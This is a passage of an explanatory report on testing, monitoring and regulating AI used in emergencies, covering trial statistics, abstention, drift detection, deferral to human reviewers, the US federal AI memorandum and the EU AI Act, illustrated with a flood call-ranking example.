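A system that was wrong 1% of the time or more would therefore pass less than 5% of such tests. After a clean result, the agency can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error support a limit of about 3/*n*. If one error occurs, the agency needs 473 trials in total to support the same 1% limit.

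The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent. Three hundred buildings hit by one storm share the same terrain, building styles, light, camera and type of damage. A model that works well in those conditions will probably be right about nearly all the buildings, so the 300th correct answer adds little evidence beyond the first few.

Suppose a damage model makes no errors in four storms out of five but mislabels 30% of the buildings in the fifth, perhaps because the terrain is new to it. If all storms damage the same number of buildings, its overall error rate is 6%. A test on 300 buildings from one randomly chosen storm has an 80% chance of showing no errors, but if the 300 buildings came from 300 different storms, the chance would be less than one in 100 million.

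For failures of this kind, each storm counts as one trial, so the agency that tested 300 buildings from one storm has run one trial. To claim with 95% confidence that the model breaks down in fewer than one storm in five, the agency would need to test it on 14 storms and see no breakdowns. The Texas A&M group had images from ten disasters and kept four for testing. If the model had no breakdowns in those four, the group could rule out only a breakdown rate above about 53% at the same confidence level.

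More buildings from the same storm cannot make up for this. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studied a related problem in language models, where developers try to use near misses in a test to forecast the worst failures in use. The forecast can be far too optimistic when the test lacks a rare kind of input that turns up later. On real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested.

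Guaranteeing accuracy separately for each group also takes more data. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many answers someone must check to certify a system that abstains. Suppose an agency wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of the answers are correct, and 95% actually are. Checking 179 answers gives it an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. If it wants the same assurance for each of 50 groups, such as districts or languages, it must check 450 answers per group, or 22,500 altogether. If only 91% of the answers are correct, just above the target, it must check 13,407 per group, or about 670,000 altogether. An aid organisation would probably have to settle for a guarantee that covers all its users together, which could hide poor results for some of them.

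Stricter accuracy targets also reduce the number of requests a system can answer. When Priye and colleagues applied their method to a language model that chooses software tools, it could answer every request if 70% of its answers had to be correct, 79% of requests if the target was 80%, and only 17% if it was 90%. A better model can answer more requests at the same target. Software that moderates online comments still answered 97% of its cases with a 90% target.

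### When the mix of requests changes

A certificate applies only to requests like those in the test. Priye and colleagues examined what happens when the requests change, using classifiers that sort messages to an automated assistant by what the user wants. The system should decline out-of-scope messages, which fit none of the categories. These made up 6.25% of the original data. When the researchers raised their share to 30% without changing the threshold, precision fell to 75.3%, so about one answer in four was wrong.

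A disaster could easily cause this kind of change. A chatbot built to answer questions about shelters might suddenly receive questions about contaminated water or missing relatives.

One repair is to reweight the old test data so that out-of-scope messages count for 30% of it, then choose a new threshold. The researchers also simulated a harder problem, in which messages looked the same but some answers that were once confident and correct became wrong. Reweighting cannot fix this because the inputs have not changed, so they collected new labels instead.

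| Change | Repair | Share of requests answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true share | 45.5% | 93.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with an estimated share | 68.7% | 86.7% |
| Some right answers become wrong (5% severity) | New labels | 51.7% | 91.3% |
| Some right answers become wrong (10% severity) | New labels | 0% | No answers |

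Reweighting with the true share restored precision, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests. In a real emergency, nobody would know the true share. With an estimated share, the system answered more requests, but roughly 13% of its answers were wrong. That is about 91 wrong answers per 1,000 requests, compared with about 30 when the share was known.

At 10% severity the system stopped answering altogether. This is correct for a rule that requires proof of reliability, and it protects users from wrong answers, but it leaves the service without a working tool until somebody improves the model.

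All these repairs begin after someone has noticed the change. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that had correct labels for 5% of requests. When the change had a severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one labelled request, the system would have received 40,000 requests by the 2,000th probe. Larger changes are easier to detect, but a gradual one could do a lot of harm before the monitor detected it.

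### Detecting failure without labels

Labels are scarce in the first days of a disaster, so a monitor that works without them would be valuable. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed one called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It uses disagreement between slightly different versions of the same model. Many versions can fit the training data and give similar answers on familiar cases, but they often disagree on unfamiliar ones.

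The method replaces the fixed last layer of a neural network with a range of plausible last layers. Before the system goes into use, the software repeatedly draws batches of familiar cases, samples many versions of the model, and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main prediction. In use, it does the same for each batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if this rate is higher than in 90% of the familiar batches, which should keep false alarms to about one batch in ten when the kind of cases hasn't changed.

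The researchers tested D3M on three changes known to make models less accurate. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M detected the problem, by the number of unlabelled cases in the batch.

| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

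With 50 tissue images, detection was nearly certain. The heart disease results varied so much between repeated runs that the drop from 38% to 25% is probably noise. An older method, Detectron, did better on the heart records with 20 and 50 cases. However, it needs the original training data and must retrain the model during use, which would be awkward on a laptop in a field office.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on later ones. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and ran it on older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. A detector that reacts to any unfamiliar input would be less useful here, because hospital data are always changing a little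 and staff would learn to ignore its alarms.

D3M relies on disagreement between versions of a model, so it can't detect a mistake that every version makes. It would miss a pure concept shift, such as flooding that damages ground floors but leaves roofs intact, and somebody would still have to visit some of the houses to check for damage.

### Changed conditions or broken data

An alarm also doesn't identify what has gone wrong. If a district's count of people in need suddenly drops to zero, people may have recovered, or reports may have stopped arriving. These possibilities call for opposite responses, and some of the humanitarian models that Utkar describes failed to distinguish between them.

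*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that separates them. An engineer starts with older data whose correct answers are known. If the system's logs show that 40% of the new records are missing a field, the engineer removes that field from 40% of the old ones. The engineer then reweights the old records to match the new mix of people, runs the model on them and counts its errors. This estimates the model's current accuracy before any new outcomes are available. Repeating the test with the field restored estimates how much a repair would help.

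In one example, the researchers used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. They simulated several faults and compared the model's estimated accuracy with its true accuracy. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Missing data | Out-of-date data |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Reweight for the mix of customers only | 4.9 | 5.0 |
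| Reweight and reproduce the fault | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Reweighting produced most of the improvement. Reproducing the fault helped further and also helped set repair priorities. In one week, a failure that affected many records had little effect on the model's performance, while a less obvious error in the payment data did much more damage.

In week 8, the worst week in the example, the share of customers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply, but the method's estimate did not show the drop. The simulated faults were not responsible, and the researchers did not establish the cause. In their main experiments, they also made the method's task easier by specifying which faults had occurred. An emergency service would have to find the faults itself while its staff were already busy.

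### Who takes the cases that the system declines

Each of these methods passes work to people, and tends to pass more when they have the least time for it. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases on a normal day and declines 10% of them. Staff can review 120 cases a day, so they can handle the 100 declined. After an earthquake, 3,000 cases arrive in a day, and the system declines 30% because they are less familiar. The total number of cases has tripled, but the number staff must review has grown ninefold to 900, and 780 of those are still waiting at the end of the first day.

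The declined cases are also likely to be harder, so each may take longer than the average case did before the software was introduced. A silent trial can measure how many cases a system would decline in an ordinary month, but few such trials include a disaster.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when a system should pass a case on if reviewers have a queue. Let *h* be the chance that the system's answer is right, *c* the cost of a wrong answer, and *M*(*b*) the full cost of adding a case when *b* cases are already waiting, including the delay it causes for later ones. The system should pass the case on when

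*c*(1 − *h*) > *M*(*b*).

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 and a referral to a reviewer carries a penalty of 5 when nobody is waiting, the system should refer every case in which it has less than a 95% chance of being right. If a long queue raises the referral penalty to 30, the system should refer only cases in which that chance is below 70%. In a simulation with medical exam questions, whenever reviewers could not keep up, a method that accounted for the queue did better than one that ignored it.

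The rule is sensible, since a case at the back of a long queue may get no useful answer at all. But in a crisis the system also gives answers that it would withhold at quieter times. Saketos and colleagues assume that accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same. It may well fall in a disaster, so the system would accept lower confidence just as its answers became less reliable. An emergency service that adopts such a rule should set in advance the level of risk at which a person must review the case, however long the queue.

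The model also assumes that reviewers are always right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) drops that assumption, because people's performance changes with fatigue and other factors. Its method uses each expert's recent record of accuracy to decide whether to refer a case to them. That is more realistic, but an emergency service would seldom have an up-to-date record, because it learns the correct answers late.

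Abstention can also hide errors, because staff review only the cases the system declines and never find out which of its accepted answers were wrong. If early results overstate the system's accuracy on some kind of case, it will stop referring those cases and nobody will correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by assuming low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise, which means more referrals at the start. An agency could instead have staff check a random sample of the accepted answers. Either method takes reviewers' time, but without one of them the agency cannot know whether its threshold is still right.

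### The case for partial coverage

Defenders of abstention can reply that a system can be useful without answering everything. If software can reliably identify 600 undamaged houses out of 1,000, inspectors can spend their time on the other 400. Even the reweighted classifier, which answered only 45.5% of requests, would spare staff nearly half the work.

The best evidence for this comes from hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that repeatedly estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis. The model uses conformal prediction to compare each patient's data with earlier examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, it marks the case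 "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

The researchers tested the system on records from emergency departments and intensive care units at two US medical centres. It abstained on about 20% of assessments of patients without sepsis and 8% of assessments of patients with sepsis. In the emergency department of the centre that supplied no training data, it produced 78% fewer false alarms per hour than a simpler neural network.

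That comparison probably overstates what abstention achieved. COMPOSER also handled missing data differently from the simpler network, which may have contributed to the reduction. Alarm precision barely changed, at 13.4% compared with 13.0%. If false alarms had fallen by 78% and true alarms had stayed the same, precision would have risen to about 40%. Either many true alarms disappeared as well, or the reduction and the precision were calculated from different counts of alarms.

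Two emergency departments in San Diego later used COMPOSER on live patients (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) reports that its introduction was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. This is encouraging because it measures patient outcomes, not only predictions. But the hospitals introduced the model as part of a wider effort to improve care and did not randomise patients, so other changes may have contributed. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of declining unfamiliar cases.

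Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. If a nurse sees no alarm in either situation, abstention has the same effect as a reassuring answer. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with too much missing data could get more laboratory tests. The newer system also refers cases to a language model when COMPOSER's risk score falls in a range where it is least informative. The language model helps determine whether the patient has sepsis or a condition that resembles it.

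Hospitals can also check the same case repeatedly, which many emergency services cannot do. COMPOSER reassesses each patient over time, so a case that it declines at noon may be clear an hour later. In a typical group of patients, only about 1% of those with sepsis had every assessment declined during the period that mattered. A damage model may get only one photograph of a house, and if it declines that photograph, the condition of the house stays unknown until a person inspects it.

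## Testing rules for emergency and other high-impact AI

A system that passes difficult cases to people still makes mistakes on the cases it keeps, so someone has to decide beforehand how many mistakes are acceptable. Two sets of binding rules address this: a White House memorandum for US federal agencies, and the European Union's AI Act, whose emergency provisions do not apply until December 2027. Both require testing, but neither sets a minimum accuracy for emergency systems.

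### The US memorandum

In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) tells agencies to adopt AI faster but to take precautions with "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or public safety.

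The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services, patient diagnosis, weapon detection in law enforcement and decisions about federal benefits. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

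- Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model can send it queries and examine the outputs.
- Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
- Monitor the system for harm and for changes in its data or setting, which would include distribution shift.
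- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- Offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate.
- Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must reassess each waiver every year and publish a summary of it.

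The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Seattle's dispatchers or Baltimore County's schools. It also leaves out software that follows only handwritten rules. A federal earthquake alert built entirely on such rules would be exempt, although the failure in Turkey shows that rule-based software can be dangerous too.

National security systems are exempt as well, so Maven is almost certainly exempt. The Pentagon has its own policy, called Responsible AI, but *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found problems with staffing and coordination. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the policy had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month of the Minab strike.

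### What agencies had done by the deadline

Compliance was uneven among the 28 agencies FedScoop contacted for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review.

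The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no updates. The public therefore could not check the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which is part of Homeland Security and is the agency most involved in federal disaster response.

Other agencies relabelled systems instead of meeting the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact. Both were Microsoft Copilot products, so the new label may well be right. But the phrase "principal basis" leaves much room for judgement. Vought lists pre-employment screening among the presumed high-impact uses. Yet FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office advised in August that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category. The Small Business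 Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

An emergency agency could make the same argument about software that only advises dispatchers. The memorandum partly addresses this, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But the agency itself judges how much its dispatchers rely on the software, and Copenhagen's experience suggests that their reliance is hard to gauge without a trial.

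### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical crews, or to prioritise their dispatch. It also lists emergency patient triage systems. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association, explains to call centres that the Act places these systems under a specific framework rather than banning them.

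Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must identify foreseeable risks and test the system against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and when it may be unsafe. The design must let people override or stop the system and help them stay aware of automation bias.

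The emergency service must also follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent and trained people, and suspend the system if it may present a serious risk. A public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

These duties are more specific than those in the US memorandum, and they cover local services as well as national ones. But the Act's list of emergency uses is narrower. A drone damage map would probably fall outside it unless the provider intended the map for setting dispatch priorities. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Maven.

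A further exemption covers systems on the list that pose no significant risk, as the digital rights group Access Now notes in its submission on the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of employment software that compiles attendance records without scoring anyone. Software that ranks emergency calls is very unlikely to qualify, but a separate program that only transcribes the calls might, even though a missing word in the transcript could change the ranking.

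The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emergency call systems because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. For systems already in service by the 2027 date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A public emergency service that installs call-ranking software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply.

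### Voluntary frameworks

Neither set of rules applies to most American fire departments. FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026) recommends that they use the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Much of this advice matches the binding rules, including documenting a system's limits and having a way to deactivate it if it performs badly.

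A department can ignore this advice without breaking a rule or having to explain itself, so the advice may achieve little. Seattle's fire department, for example, apparently took almost no action on the city's 2019 advice about AI bias. A framework becomes binding if a city writes it into a supplier's contract or a donor makes it a condition of a grant.

Voluntary standards can also go further than the law. In *Responsible AI in Humanitarian Delivery*, Madigan treats human oversight of high-stakes decisions as a minimum and wants affected communities to be able to veto a system. Neither the memorandum nor the Act gives them that power. The UK government is funding a framework for humanitarian AI, but Madigan describes it as forthcoming.

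### An example: ranking calls in a flood

Suppose a regional emergency service wants software to rank calls during floods. On an ordinary day the service receives 500 calls and can send help to all of them. In a severe flood it receives 4,000 and has 30 boats. The software transcribes each call and marks it "urgent", "soon" or "can wait". Dispatchers then decide where to send the boats.

The service first lists what could go wrong and uses the list to set operating limits and other safeguards.

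| Hazard | Operating limit or safeguard |
|---|---|
| The software mishears an accent or a bad line | Use only in tested languages; a person reviews calls with poor sound |
| An old map shows a flooded street as dry | Use only with water levels less than an hour old |
| Servers slow down under the load | Use only up to the tested rate of 400 calls an hour |
| A caller's situation gets worse after the call | Rank the call again if the caller rings back or the water rises |
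| Dispatchers stop looking at "can wait" calls | Staff review a random sample every hour |

The service sets acceptance levels before any testing. The software must mark at least 95% of life-threatening calls as urgent in every test flood. It must also mark no more than a quarter of all calls as urgent, since a system that marked every call urgent would be useless for ranking them.

The service has recordings from four past floods that the developer did not use, and each flood includes 50 life-threatening calls. The software marks 50, 50, 50 and 44 of these calls as urgent. Its overall sensitivity is 97% (194 out of 200), but it fails because its sensitivity in the fourth flood is only 88%. A service that chose its standard after seeing the results could easily have used the average and approved the software. Even a pass in all four floods would be limited evidence, because they count as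 only four trials.

**Staged release.** After the developer fixes the problem, the service tests the new version on recordings from other floods. It then runs a silent trial during ordinary storms. Next, dispatchers in one district use the software in a minor flood, with a random half of its rankings hidden for comparison. The service expands use only if the software meets a preset standard at each stage. A severe flood may not come for years, so the software will probably have had no live test in such conditions when one does.

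Dispatchers need a way to rank calls without AI if the software fails. They could follow a printed card and ask whether water is inside the building, whether everyone can reach a higher floor, and whether anyone depends on electrical medical equipment. This fallback has to work without power or a network, since both are likely to fail in a flood. Staff should practise it, perhaps by turning the software off for one shift a month.

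**Conditions for switching off.** The service names one person on each shift to turn the software off if it goes outside its operating limits. It also needs a rule for errors that appear during use. Suppose staff review 50 randomly chosen "can wait" calls every hour, and that 0.5% of such calls are actually life-threatening when the software works well, compared with 5% when it has a serious fault.

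| Switch off if an hourly sample contains | Chance of a needless switch-off in 24 hours | Chance of catching a serious fault within one hour | Chance within three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more life-threatening calls | 47% | 72% | 98% |
| 3 or more life-threatening calls | 5% | 46% | 84% |

The stricter rule catches faults sooner but would turn off good software in nearly half of all day-long floods. The stricter rule makes sense if the printed card works almost as well as the software. If the card is much worse, the service should accept slower detection. Staff should send help to any life-threatening call they find in the sample, whichever rule the service uses.

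The binding rules require only some of these steps.

| Step | US memorandum | EU AI Act, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Required, as part of the impact assessment | Required |
| Operating limits | Purpose required; recording a purchased system's limits only encouraged | Required in the instructions, which the service must follow |
| Acceptance levels set in advance | Not required | Required, but the provider chooses them |
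| Staged release | Not required; pilots allowed | Not required; real-world tests allowed |
| Fallback without AI | Fail-safe required "when practicable", but it need not be free of AI | Not required; backup plans are one way to show robustness |
| Switch-off conditions | Plan to discontinue required, without set triggers | Means of stopping required, and suspension if use may present a serious risk |

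A provider could comply with the Act by setting a low acceptance level and meeting it. A federal agency could comply with the memorandum by testing the software on calls from dry weeks, if it concluded that these reflected real use. Neither rule requires a held-out event test, which exposed the weakness in the fourth flood.

### When records stand in for evidence

Critics of such rules worry that completed forms will replace evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) develops this criticism using automated cars. California had companies report how far they drove in tests and how often the automated system disengaged. A low disengagement rate may mean the software is good or the company chose easy roads. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

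Federal crash reports count crashes but not the miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash. A study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo cars supports stronger conclusions because it compares the cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but its result depends on which drivers and roads the researchers chose for comparison.

Lin and colleagues identify five mismatches between a record and the claim people base on it. All five could occur in the flood example.

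| Mismatch | How it could appear in the flood service's records |
|---|---|
| What the record measures | The log shows how fast the software ranked calls, not whether boats reached the right people |
| Opportunity to fail | The service received no complaints in a year without a flood |
| Conditions of use | The test calls came from ordinary storms |
| How errors enter the record | An error appears only if someone reports it, and a caller who drowned cannot |
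| Access and independence | The supplier holds the logs and decides what counts as an error |

The paper recommends starting with the claim, such as "this software finds life-threatening calls in severe floods", and then working out what data would support it. It advises planning this before deployment, because a service may never recover information it failed to collect. The paper argues for this approach but does not measure how often records mislead people, and it acknowledges that the proposal needs further study outside driving.

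The federal compliance records give the criticism some support. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 810 entries, nine for each of 90 uses, but a completed entry does not show that a test resembled real use. Independent review is weak under both sets of rules. The memorandum requires a reviewer who works for the same agency, and under the Act the provider of a call-ranking system certifies its own compliance without an outside assessor.

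Paperwork still has some value as a check. Reporters could see the gap between NASA's statement and its progress only because NASA had to publish an inventory. The Kenwood High School investigators could not confirm that staff had received training because they had no attendance logs. The rules would be stronger if they required the forms to include results. For the flood software, the number of past floods in the test and the sensitivity in each would be more informative than a statement that testing is complete.

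### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and people may die in a flood while useful software is still on trial. A rough calculation shows when this objection is right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the flood software works and would save six lives in a severe flood, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault and would cost ten. Using it untested would save, on average,

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 lives per flood.

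Suppose also that six months of testing would find any fault, and that one severe flood will come some time after that. Testing then prevents an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 deaths in that flood. If there is a 10% chance of a severe flood during the six months, waiting leads to an average of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 more deaths, so the service should test first. If forecasters expect a severe flood next week, waiting leads to 2.8 more deaths, and the service should use the software now.

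The second conclusion depends on the 20% chance of a fault, which nobody can reliably estimate before testing. If the chance were above 37.5%, using the software untested would cause more deaths than it prevented.

Both sets of rules already allow for emergencies. A US agency can run a limited pilot or waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk. Under the Act, civil protection authorities facing an imminent threat to life can start using a high-risk system without prior authorisation if they apply for it during or soon after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system immediately.

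The rules also cause little delay at present. The European duties do not yet apply to emergency call systems, and the memorandum gave agencies a year to make existing systems comply. A service can also do most of the work in dry months by collecting recordings, setting acceptance levels and practising the fallback, which leaves far less testing to do when a flood is approaching.
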